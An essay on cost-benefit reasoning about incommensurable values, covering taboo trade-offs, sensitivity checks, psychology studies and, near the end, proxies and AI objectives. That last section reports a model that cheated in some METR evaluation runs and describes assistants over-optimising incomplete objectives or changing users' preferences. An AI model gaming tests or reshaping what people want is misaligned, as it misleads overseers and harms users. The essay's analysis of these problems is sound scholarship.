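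Counting rights violations as costs has another odd result. If violating someone's right costs 100 points, then violating one person's right to prevent two similar violations saves 100. Many people think that a surgeon may not kill one patient for his organs even to stop two other surgeons from doing the same. They object to his doing the killing, and a total of violations doesn't show who commits them. Hansson argues more generally that a benefit to one person may be larger than a harm to another and still not cancel it.

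In *Philosophical Problems in Cost–Benefit Analysis* (2007), Hansson describes cost-benefit analysis as the only well-developed form of applied consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Critics complain that the method neglects matters such as justice, and Hansson reports two answers from its defenders. One is that analysts can price inequality, or anything else, and include it, though he remarks that people mention such complete analyses in defence of the method much more often than they carry them out. The other is that the calculation covers only some aspects of a decision, and that people should discuss the rest separately.

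For promises and rights, the second answer is better. The woman can first rule out any option that would break a promise she ought to keep, then calculate the costs and benefits of the rest. She may still make exceptions, for instance if working on Friday would prevent a fatal accident. She would then be deciding that the emergency releases her from the promise, not that someone has offered her enough to break it.

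### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have studied how people react when someone puts a price on a value they consider beyond price. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock report that people find being asked how much money their children are worth offensive, not merely confusing. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues call a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important and refuses to weigh it against ordinary goods.

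In the first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged two kinds of transaction. Five were routine, such as paying for food or a house cleaner. Nine were sales that the law forbids or that many people condemn, including those of body organs, votes and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 4.48 for the second kind and 2.68 for the first. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected, while the libertarians hardly minded, though there were only 12 of them.

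Liberals and conservatives also said they were more willing to join a campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they had just read the list of sales (5.68 and 5.46 out of 7) than if they answered before reading it (4.35 and 4.48).

The second experiment gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages a hospital. In one version, he can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save Johnny, who is five, or on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In another, he has only one liver available for transplant and must choose between Johnny and another sick boy. Tetlock and colleagues call the first a taboo trade-off, because it weighs a life against money, and the second a tragic one, because it weighs a life against a life. They also varied which option Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

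| Robert's decision | Life against money: outrage | Life against life: outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Chooses the alternative | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Decides quickly | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Decides after long thought | 4.48 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert when he took a long time to choose between two boys, but worse of him when he took a long time to choose between a boy and money. They judged him most harshly (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. A careful cost-benefit calculation involves thinking for a long time about such a choice, so an adviser who does one well may offend the client.

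The outrage doesn't show that Robert was wrong. Better equipment and better doctors also save lives, though the story doesn't include how many. If the $1,000,000 would save three other children, he is choosing between lives, and it looks like a choice between a life and money only because it is described in dollars.

How a trade-off is described affects people's answers. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by taboo trade-offs often go along with them when they are presented as routine or tragic. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that taboos on weapons also constrain individuals much less when they conflict with another norm, citing General George Marshall's proposal to use chemical weapons. Many people who call a value untradeable therefore do not treat it that way in every situation.

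People who refuse a trade and then accept it under a new description may still have meant their refusal. Someone who refuses to let a child die for the sake of a hospital's budget, but agrees when she learns that the money will save other children, still values a child's life as much as she did before. Others probably accept the trade just because the new description is more comfortable. We can't tell from the studies so far how many people belong to each group, and the people judging Robert were reading about a stranger, not giving up anything themselves.

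Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, suggest that sacred values can make a choice easier, because people refuse to trade them away instead of weighing them. In two experiments, they found that how difficult a decision seemed followed a different pattern from how upsetting it was. A client who immediately refuses to consider an option may have a firm principle or may be avoiding an unpleasant thought, and the analyst can't tell which from the speed of her answer.

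### Whether choices reveal a rate

An economist may reply that these arguments are beside the point because people choose anyway. If the woman turns down $200 of overtime to visit her father, the visit must be worth at least $200 to her. Given enough choices like this, an economist could work out her rate of exchange without asking her an insulting question. Governments also reveal a rate when they build one road barrier and not another.

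The reply is right that she can't avoid choosing, and that choices are often better evidence than declarations. But a single choice shows only what she preferred on one occasion, and it sets only a limit on what the visit is worth to her. Suppose that the next Thursday, with her father's condition and everything else unchanged, she takes the $200 and works. If she has a fixed rate, the visit must be worth exactly $200 to her, so she should always work for $210 and never for $190. If she sometimes refuses $210 and sometimes accepts $190, no single rate fits her choices. She may be making mistakes, but the small-improvement argument suggests that she may instead have good reasons on both sides and no rate that settles the matter.

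In that case her first choice limits her later ones only enough to protect her from the money pump. If she refuses to give up this Thursday's visit for $200, she shouldn't give it up for $150 an hour later. But she can choose differently a week later without contradicting herself, because she wasn't reporting a rate that already existed when she made the first choice.

Someone who makes many similar decisions from one budget has a stronger reason to settle on a rate. Suppose a hospital spends $5 million on a programme that saves one life, when another programme would save one life per $1 million. Moving the money would save four more people. This comparison is between one life and five, so it doesn't require lives and dollars to share a unit. The hospital should therefore use a consistent figure, at least for similar patients, even if it chooses that figure as a policy rather than discovering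 it.

Hansson thinks some differences in what we pay to save a life are justified. It may be right to spend more to protect children, or people facing risks they can't avoid. A person has even more freedom in how she spends her own evenings, and isn't obliged to treat every Thursday alike.

### Regret after the right choice

Even when someone is sure which of two options is better, she may lose something that the better one doesn't replace. Suppose a couple with a new baby leave a small flat in the city for a larger one in the suburbs, near both their offices. They scored the extra space and shorter commutes at +100 and the loss of their friends and favourite restaurants at −80, so the move came out 20 points ahead. A few months later one of them is unhappy. They go through the scores again and she agrees that moving was right, but she is still unhappy, and her partner begins to think she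 is being irrational.

He would have a point if the scores measured amounts of a single thing. Nobody who swaps one $20 note for two misses the first. But a spare bedroom doesn't replace dinner with friends, so she has lost all 80 points' worth of city life, and the total of +20 doesn't show this. Griffin calls this irreplaceability and warns against confusing it with incomparability. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, although she clearly prefers the vanilla.

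Her regret is therefore no evidence that they made the wrong decision, and they have no reason to keep revisiting it. But they can use it to decide what to do next, such as inviting their friends to the suburbs or getting a babysitter once a month and going back to the city for dinner. More space would also raise their total, but it wouldn't give her back what she misses. They are more likely to notice that difference if they keep the −80 written down alongside the +20.

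## Checking the result against what the person values

The couple who moved to the suburbs found out how much they would miss their friends only after they had gone. They might have learned some of this earlier by testing the +20 before acting on it. Four checks are easy enough for most people to try. The first uses only the figures already on the page, and in the last the person considers honestly how they feel about the answer. If the result fails a check, the list may have left out something the person values, an item may have the wrong weight, or the person may be in a passing mood.

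### Varying the uncertain numbers

Suppose the couple assumed they would both go to the office five days a week, and shorter commutes made up 60 of their 100 points of gains. If their employers let them work from home two days a week, the shorter commutes are worth only 36 points. The total falls from +20 to −4, so they should stay in the city.

The person can check the result by replacing each doubtful figure with the lowest and highest values they find believable, and noting which replacements reverse the answer. They needn't spend more time on figures that don't reverse it. They should also vary several figures together, because small errors add up. If they lower the 100 points of gains by 12% and raise the 80 points of losses by 12%, the losses from the move slightly exceed the gains (88 − 89.6 = −1.6), though neither change alone would reverse the result.

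A reversal shows only that they don't know the original figure well enough for this decision, not that the figure was wrong. They can find out about working from home by asking their employers. But nobody can tell them whether losing their friends should count for −80 or −110, so they would have to think harder about that, preferably when a bad commute isn't affecting their judgment.

This check misses any benefit the person left out of the calculation, as an example from an online forum shows. A man does martial arts for exercise and self-defence, and realises that he could get both in less time by jogging to work and carrying pepper spray. Suppose his classes take five hours a week and cost $15, jogging would take two hours, and he values an hour at $8. Jogging comes out ahead by 3 × 8 + 15 = $39 a week. The result looks very safe, because it holds even if he doubles the value of exercise,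 halves the value of self-defence, or treats his time as worthless. But it holds only because he has listed just those two benefits, assumed that both plans provide them equally, and found that the classes take more time and money.

*The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010), a commentary in a psychology journal, grants that such a calculation may be the best way to decide under "closed-world assumptions", which roughly means that the problem's description already includes everything relevant. But it argues that those assumptions almost never hold, and that without them the method often "substitutes counting for thinking". This criticism seems right about someone who only varies the numbers she already has, but too harsh if she also looks for what is missing.

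### Recomputing on a second yardstick

Someone who has compared options by money or specifications can compare them again by experienced utility, asking how each option would feel. Suppose a woman is choosing between two pairs of headphones at the same price. The first runs for 50 hours between charges and the second for 20, but the second sounds better to her. She is about to buy the first pair because 50 is so much more than 20. But when she asks herself which pair she would enjoy more, she says the second.

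Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2003), in *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision*, found that people were systematically more likely to favour the option with the better economic value, quantitative specifications or functions when making a decision than when predicting their experience. Benjamin and colleagues found a similar tendency to favour money in their survey.

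Hsee and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may be too "cold". They judge choices by predicted enjoyment, and by that standard it is a mistake to choose the option one expects to enjoy less. It may not be a mistake by another standard, because people can mispredict what they will enjoy and can sensibly want more from a choice than enjoyment. So when two standards disagree, there is reason to look for the cause before deciding which to follow.

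The woman can ask what she would do with the extra 30 hours of battery life. If she would charge the headphones every night alongside her phone, the extra hours are of no use to her, and she gave them too much weight. If she remembers that she goes on week-long hikes, she left the hikes out when she predicted how much she would enjoy each pair. If she tried the second pair while the shop was playing her favourite song, she should listen to both again on another day.

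Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence when both use the same list of costs and benefits. The martial artist might rate each hour of drills at 1 on a scale from −10 to 10, so five hours total 5. He might also rate each hour of jogging at 1 and each hour he saves at 2, so two hours of jogging and three saved hours total 8. Jogging scores higher again, but he has rated only how he feels during the classes, and he may go to them for another reason.

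### Asking for the same value in a different way

People can choose one of two bets yet put a higher price on the other, so asking only once what something is worth is seldom enough. Another question is whether a shopper would still want a coat if its label didn't show the old price. A third is about sunk costs, the money or effort a person has already spent and can't get back.

In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, the psychologist Richard Nisbett gives the example of someone who bought tickets months ago for tonight's basketball game in a nearby city. The star of the team isn't playing, the opponents are weaker than expected, and it has started to snow. Many people would go so as not to waste the tickets. In *Do you think like an economist?* (2015), Nisbett suggests that they imagine they hadn't paid and ask whether they would buy tickets now. If not, they should stay at home.

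This question is slightly wrong. Suppose the ticket cost $50, seeing the game is now worth $20 to her, and she would pay $5 to avoid the drive. She wouldn't buy a ticket for $50, so by Nisbett's test she should stay home. But the $50 is gone either way, and going leaves her $15 better off than staying home. She should ask instead whether she would go if a friend had given her the ticket. Nisbett's other example, about a dish of stroganoff that took hours to arrive, avoids the problem because he asks only whether the diner would still eat it if she hadn't waited.

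She can also consider each option on its own. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people usually compare options side by side when choosing but then experience only one, and that an attribute can matter differently in the two situations. A couple who see two living rooms on the same afternoon may pay a great deal for the one that is half a metre wider, then never notice the width again. If they describe an ordinary evening in each room separately, they may find the descriptions are the same.

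When two questions get different answers, she should first check whether one question included something irrelevant, such as an old price or money already spent, and if so drop its answer. If the second answer comes with a new reason, such as her brother being at the game, her list was incomplete. If both questions are fair and no new reason appears, she hasn't settled the weight and should check whether both figures lead to the same decision. If her answers change from day to day but not from question to question, that suggests her mood is affecting them.

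### Imagining the answer

For the last check, she imagines that someone has told her the result of the calculation. The martial artist can tell himself that from next week he will jog to work, carry the spray and never go to a class again. If this makes him sad, even though he would get the same exercise and be just as safe, he probably has a reason for going that he hasn't acknowledged, perhaps that he thinks martial arts are cool.

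He can look for the reason by changing the imagined plan one feature at a time. If he would be happy to jog with the people from his class, it is their company he would miss. If company makes no difference but he cheers up at the idea of learning to fence, he probably wants to be good at something impressive. He should add whatever he finds to the list and give it a weight, like everything else. Jogging is ahead by $39 a week, so his sadness alone doesn't settle the matter. He should keep going to the classes if what he would miss is worth more than that to him.

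Sometimes his reluctance is about an item he has already counted. If he is uneasy about walking home at night with only a can of spray, he was wrong to score the two plans equally for self-defence, and he should correct that score rather than add a new item.

He can check whether he is just in a bad mood by imagining the opposite result. If the thought of keeping the classes depresses him just as much, he may be tired, or may dislike having to decide at all. He can also wait a week and try again, though not straight after a good class. Thaler's friend might have felt a pang in the shop if someone had told her to give up the king-size quilt and its $150 discount, but the feeling would probably have passed by the time she made her bed.

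Attachment to a habit is harder to detect because it doesn't fade in a week. He could ask himself whether, if he had been jogging for years, he would now give up three more hours and $15 a week to start martial arts. If he wouldn't, he may be reluctant to quit mainly because he dislikes change. But he may also have friends at the class that a beginner wouldn't have, so he should look for such differences before dismissing his reluctance.

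### Do people who calculate do better?

The calculation and these checks take time. Whether they are worth that time depends partly on whether people who reason explicitly about costs and benefits end up better off.

In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) studied people who already had extensive training in the rules of microeconomics, and untrained people whom they randomly assigned to a brief course. In both groups, training affected how people reasoned and what they reported doing. According to Nisbett, the sessions lasted less than an hour and taught students to ignore sunk costs and consider opportunity costs. Two weeks later, the researchers telephoned the students, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, and asked about situations that looked nothing like those in the course. The trained students followed the rules more often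 than the untrained ones.

Random assignment makes the study good evidence that people can learn cost-benefit rules. But it measured whether people's answers agreed with the rules, so it can't show that following them made anyone better off. This measure can also count a sensible person as mistaken. Someone who keeps going to prepaid tennis lessons after a painful injury would seem to be going only because she has already paid, even if she expects treatment to let her play without pain.

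According to Nisbett, the same three researchers gave problems about policy and everyday life to economists, biologists and humanities professors at the University of Michigan for *Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice?* (1993). One problem concerned the university's decision to replace an old hospital that had been extremely expensive to build. That expense was sunk, so it was no reason to keep the building. The economists were much more likely than the others to follow cost-benefit rules, while the biologists and humanities professors did little better than their students. Undergraduates who had taken one economics course did no better than those who had taken none.

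Professors who regularly used cost-benefit rules had higher salaries and bigger raises, and undergraduates who used them more had higher grades. Nisbett considers whether these students were simply more intelligent, and answers that students whose grades were better than expected from their SAT scores were also more likely to use the rules.

This evidence is weaker than the training experiment because nobody assigned people to use the rules. Diligent students may both study harder and think more carefully about the problems. Economics professors also tend to earn more than humanities professors, whether or not they use the rules, and Nisbett doesn't say in his summary whether the comparison was within departments. He also omits the sample sizes and the size of the differences.

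The outcomes measured here are money and grades. Nisbett reasonably calls these outcomes that people desire, but the finding might not hold with a different measure. A professor who drops a hopeless project may finish another paper and get a raise. She may gain as much by dropping a student who takes up too much of her time, but think worse of herself for it.

### Giving reasons for what one likes

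The best-known evidence against explicit reasoning comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 college students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course, which is close to what a decision analyst would ask of them. Both exercises moved students' choices away from expert opinion, which came from student evaluations of the courses.

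Agreement with experts is a poor measure of how well a student has chosen a jam, because a student who likes a brand the experts dislike should still buy it. Wilson raised this objection when he and new colleagues ran another experiment, which measured whether people were happy with what they had chosen.

For *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their degree and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home, with nobody watching.

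Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 (95%) took a poster of a painting, as did 14 of the 22 who had (64%). An average of 25 days later, an experimenter telephoned and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Their answers were scored on a scale where zero is about average and one unit is roughly a standard deviation. The women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others +0.26.

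Wilson and colleagues think the reasons that came to mind were the ones that are easy to put into words. It is easier to say what is good about a joke than what is good about a Monet. The women who analysed their reasons gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and only 0.92 for disliking it, and then rated the posters in line with what they had written. Once a poster was on the wall, they stopped thinking about their reasons and went back to judging it as they normally would. (Franklin, whose method also begins with writing down reasons, joked in his autobiography that a reasonable creature can find a reason for anything he has a mind to do.)

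The drop in satisfaction showed up both in what the women had done with their posters and what they said about them, so it doesn't depend on one kind of question. This makes the poster study more convincing than the jam study. But it was small, and its explanation fits only part of the data. If giving reasons did harm by making people switch to a humorous poster, women who gave reasons but still chose a painting should have been as satisfied as those who chose one without giving reasons. Yet they scored −0.10, compared with 0.23. Some of them may have switched from one painting to the other, but Wilson and colleagues accept that the explanation needs a more direct test. Wilson and Schooler worked on both the jam and the poster studies, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first.

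The results may also depend on who is choosing and what they are choosing. Among women who had taken fewer art courses, those who gave reasons scored −0.54 and those who didn't scored 0.21. Among women who had taken more, those who gave reasons scored −0.02 and those who didn't scored 0.14. With so few people, this difference between the less and more experienced women could be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues don't expect giving reasons to cause the same problem when someone chooses a can opener, because people can easily say what makes a can opener good.

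These findings conflict with those of Larrick and his colleagues less than they seem to. The students in the training experiment learned to ignore sunk costs and consider alternatives, neither of which required them to explain why they liked something, as the women in the poster experiment had to do. A person can follow the economists' rules and still choose a poster without explaining why they like it.

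A person who needs to write down her reasons can protect herself by ranking the options first. If her ranking changes afterward, she should ask whether she learned something or just found one option easier to describe. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes the way explaining it does. The martial artist should therefore notice how sad he is before looking for the reason.

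### Tossing a coin

Posters and jam are minor purchases. To study larger decisions for *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2016) invited people struggling with a decision to toss a virtual coin on a website. He collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, on questions ranging from dyeing one's hair to leaving one's partner. He calls the result heads whenever the coin recommended a change. Two and six months later, he asked people to rate their happiness from 1 to 10.

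People who made a change were happier than people who didn't, but they might have differed in other ways. Levitt therefore compared people who got heads with people who got tails, since only luck separated them. For important decisions, such as quitting a job, the heads group was 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made a change after six months, and about 0.24 points happier. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did, the whole happiness difference came from the 11.2% whose decision it changed. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives a gain of about 2.15 points per person in that group.

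| Decision | Effect of changing after two months | Effect of changing after six months |
|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 0.55 (0.50) | 2.15 (0.65) |
| Quitting a job | 0.91 (1.77) | 5.20 (2.31) |
| Breaking up | 0.64 (0.82) | 2.70 (1.26) |
| All less important decisions | −0.07 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.19) |

The standard errors in brackets show how uncertain the estimates are. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so quitting a job could have added anything from half a point to nearly ten points.

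Dividing by 0.112 also magnifies any mistake about ninefold. Suppose that being told to stay in a bad job made people 0.1 points less happy, whatever they then did. That effect alone would add almost 0.9 points to the estimated benefit of changing. The participants were also unusual, since many followed Levitt's *Freakonomics* work and all were willing to consult a coin. Many never completed the six-month survey.

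Levitt's results don't show whether calculation helps, because he didn't compare people who calculated with people who didn't. But they are relevant when a calculation ends in a near tie. If people on the edge of a decision had weighed it correctly, those who made a change because of the coin toss should have done about as well as those who stayed put because of it. Those who made a change did better, which suggests that many had given too much weight to staying put. So someone whose figures for and against quitting a job are almost equal, and who feels reluctant mainly about leaving, might give that reluctance a little less weight.

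Levitt judges the result by the chooser's own happiness. The published version of *Heads or Tails* (2021) adds satisfaction with the decision, and people whose coin toss came up for change did better on both measures. After two months, though, Levitt found no clear gain in happiness, so someone who checked then might have concluded that leaving made no difference. He also surveyed friends and relatives, but he asked them how happy the person who tossed the coin was. A woman who cares about her partner's happiness as well as her own would also need to know how the partners were doing six months after the break-up.

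## Passing the yardstick to others: metrics, targets and AI objectives

When the martial artist imagined giving up his classes, he realised that he would miss them. If he had told an assistant to find him the cheapest way to get exercise and self-defence, she would have cancelled the classes and ordered the pepper spray, since nothing in her instructions would have given her a reason to hesitate. Someone who calculates for himself can leave part of his yardstick unwritten, because he may notice when the answer looks wrong, but anyone acting for him has to guess at whatever he leaves out.

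Something is lost when he writes down what he values, because he can list only the values he has noticed and will be tempted to list the ones another person can check. An assistant can check what a class costs, but not whether he thinks martial arts are cool. So he usually gives her a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what he values, and she then treats it as the target.

### Paying for one thing and hoping for another

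*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 paper by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes organisations that rewarded people for something other than what they wanted from them. Universities hoped that professors would teach well but promoted them for research. An insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately but judged them by the number of returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when a company pays them too little but seldom when it pays them too much, so staff learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

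The managers probably knew what accuracy was. They counted complaints because complaints are easy to count, whereas checking a payment means working through the claim again. Kerr picked cases that had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such schemes fail. But they show that people who know exactly what they want can still give others the wrong yardstick.

In the same year, the economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy. The amount of money in an economy had moved fairly predictably with other things governments cared about, so controlling it looked useful. Goodhart warned that such a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

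For example, once shops know that customers treat a former price as evidence of quality, they have a reason to invent one.

Strathern's wording is too strong, though. Aiming at a measure can do good for a while, and a small model shows when it stops.

### A proxy that helps and then harms

Suppose parents hire a tutor for ten hours a month, which he divides between exam practice and reading for pleasure. They value both for their daughter, and in each case the first few hours do more good than later ones. Let the true value of a month be

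true value = √(hours of exam practice) + √(hours of reading)

The parents can't easily see what the reading does, so they judge the tutor only by the hours of exam practice. He starts with two hours of practice and eight of reading.

| Exam practice (the proxy) | Reading | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the target helps. With two hours of practice and eight of reading, more practice adds value at a rate of 1 ÷ (2√2) ≈ 0.35 per hour, while less reading reduces it at a rate of 1 ÷ (2√8) ≈ 0.18 per hour. The two rates are equal at five hours each. After that, every hour the tutor moves from reading to practice loses more value than it adds, and by the time he has dropped reading altogether, the daughter is worse off than before her parents set a target.

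The parents could have tested their proxy beforehand, and it would have passed. When the tutor gave two to five hours of practice, the months with more practice went better. This pattern held only because the student had been getting so little practice, and the tutor changed that by pursuing the target.

The parents can avoid most of the harm without knowing the formula. If they insist on at least four hours of reading, the tutor will give six hours of practice and four of reading, for a true value of 4.45, almost the maximum. But they can set this minimum only if they have noticed that reading matters.

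In 2020 the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result about AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, more of each is better for her, and all of them compete for limited resources. A machine's objective includes only some of these features. If the machine increases that objective as far as it can, it drives the omitted features down to their lowest possible levels, because any resources spent on them could go to the features in the objective.

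They also worked out when the person's loss has no limit. The daughter's loss is limited, because a month without reading still scores 3.16. If the true value were instead the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts, five hours of each would score 3.22, and cutting reading to a hundredth of an hour would score −2.30. The score would keep falling without limit as reading approached zero. A limitless loss would be absurd for reading but not for food or air, so the harm an incomplete objective can do depends on what it leaves out.

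The result applies to a machine that optimizes its objective as far as it can, and we can infer little from it about one that stops early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the person can do better by updating the objective during the work. Parents who checked their daughter's progress every month might well have stopped the tutor at around five hours.

### People who adopt the proxy themselves

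The tutor can pursue his target and still know that the parents want more than exam practice. People can also lose sight of what they want themselves when somebody gives them a number to pursue. Christopher Hsee and colleagues tested this in *Medium Maximization*, another of their 2003 papers. They offered people either a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream or a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. Most chose the shorter task. For another group, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100. The points could only be exchanged for ice cream, 60 for vanilla and 100 for pistachio. Most of this group chose the longer task, although most people in both groups preferred vanilla.

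The points worked much like the "$150 off" on the king-size quilt. People could choose a bigger number, but it came with something they liked less. Some people may have taken the 100 points as a sign that pistachio was the better prize, but most adults already know which ice cream they like.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a slower change in his paper "Value Capture". A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually in numbers, and the simplified version takes over her reasoning. For example, she buys a step counter to improve her health and ends up caring about steps. Kerr's insurance staff presumably still knew what an accurate payment was while they were overpaying, but the woman with the step counter no longer notices a difference between reaching her step target and improving her health.

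Nguyen thinks that such numbers rarely suit the person who adopts them. A large institution needs a measure that means the same thing in every office, so the measure has to leave out whatever matters only in some offices. In his book *The Score* (January 2026), he compares metrics with the points in games. A player takes on an artificial goal because she enjoys the struggle to reach it. She can drop that goal when the game ends, but a grade average or a sales target is much harder to drop.

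One objection is that it is unclear whether anyone has lost anything. If the woman now really cares about steps, she is doing well by her present values, and a critic who disagrees is judging her by values she has given up. Her old values may not have been rich or subtle either. Plenty of people buy a step counter because they have only a vague wish to be healthier and no idea how little they walk, and seeing the number helps them.

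This seems a fair reply to anyone who distrusts numbers in general. It is less convincing when the woman would mind the change if she noticed it. Suppose she has stopped swimming with a friend because the counter doesn't work in water. She could leave it at home for a month and see whether she goes back to the pool and is glad she did. If so, the counter had been keeping her from something she still valued.

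### How to score a model that cheats

People who measure AI systems also have to decide what to count. METR, a research organisation, estimates an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, it reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some runs. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

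The lowest figure comes from treating cheating most severely, and the highest from treating it most leniently. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs of the same model. METR did not consider the figures robust, but even perfect precision would not have settled which one to use. A company that wants to hand over a long programming job should prefer the lowest figure, because it has no use for a program that passes the test only by cheating. Someone who wants to know how good the model is at getting round rules would learn more by looking at the cheating separately.

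### Learning a yardstick from choices

AI companies rarely try to write out everything their users value. A common alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the company uses its predictions as the yardstick, training the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

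*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers mean by "values" in 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87% relied on maximising utility, and 91% did not mention whose values the system should follow.

These shares probably overstate how uniform the field is. Smart and colleagues chose from papers that cited four well-known papers, most of them about human feedback, so it is unsurprising that preferences are common in the sample. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The evidence that researchers often leave values undefined is therefore stronger than the evidence about what they assume values to be.

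Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target altogether. One of their objections concerns how systems infer preferences from behaviour. A standard model assumes that people usually choose what they prefer, apart from random slips:

chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × its utility)

Here exp is the exponential function, and a larger β means fewer slips. Suppose a shopping assistant has two theories about Thaler's friend. In the first, her utilities for the double, queen and king are the dollar gains of 40, 20 and −10. In the second, they are the discounts of 50, 100 and 150. With β at 0.05, she has a 6% chance of picking the king under the first theory and a 92% chance under the second. If the assistant considered the theories equally likely beforehand, then after seeing her buy the king it would be 94% sure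 that she cares about discounts, and next time it would find her the largest discount available.

She may just have been distracted by the label. That would be a systematic mistake, and the formula allows only for random ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend modelling people as having limited time and attention, which would let the assistant recognise some purchases as mistakes. They don't think an assistant could learn both her mistakes and her preferences from her purchases alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same choices also fit a person who wants the opposite of what she picks and always gets it wrong.

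Another objection is that a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. An assistant that learns that Vito prefers sending his mother chocolates to sending her flowers has no basis for choosing a gift when she develops diabetes. If it had learned that he wants to please her without making her ill, it could choose a suitable one. Preferences also change, and an assistant that tries to satisfy them may do so more easily by changing what someone wants than by providing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think avoiding this requires a view about which changes in a person's values are legitimate, which preferences can't supply.

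### Forced comparisons

Collecting preferences in pairs causes a further problem when the person can't rank the pair. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people who compare answers usually have to pick one. Someone who finds two answers incomparable may pick the first today and the second next week. Her choices then look irrational in the data the system learns from, but only because the form didn't let her answer "I can't say".

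This matters because a system that treats its user as irrational has less reason to consult her. The obvious fix is to add the box. The data would be messier, and a lazy rater could tick the box for every hard question, but the system would no longer mistake a gap in the user's preferences for an error.

A system can also hide such a gap when it makes the choice itself. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. An agent that gives money and architecture fixed weights will always pick one city, even if its user has no such weights. An agent that only removes options worse than another in every respect will keep both. Neither method shows whether the user finds the cities equally good or can't rank them. Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't tell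 these cases apart.

That conclusion seems too sweeping. An agent could keep a range of weights, as the student choosing between law and music did, and then test what would happen if Lisbon were €20 cheaper. If the cities were equally good, Lisbon would then rank higher at every weight in the range. If each city still ranks higher at some weights, the agent should report that and let the user choose. Wang also explores a remedy that uses an ensemble.

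Researchers have already left choices open in this way for more serious decisions. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. The researchers identified the rules that could be improved on in one respect without doing worse in any other, and left policy makers to choose among the rest. In self-driving cars, by contrast, engineers usually combine safety, comfort and progress into a weighted sum and adjust the weights in test scenarios. Engineers don't claim that these weights reflect a considered judgement about how much risk a cyclist should bear.

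### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, rather than preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest starting from the idea of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It can put her lasting values ahead of a passing request, and it refuses to help her harm others.

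An assistant's role gives it some guidance when a person's preferences don't settle what to do. If Thaler's friend asked for the best deal on a quilt, a good human assistant would probably ask how big her bed was, because finding out what someone needs is part of the job. He wouldn't have to know how much she enjoys discounts to see that he should ask.

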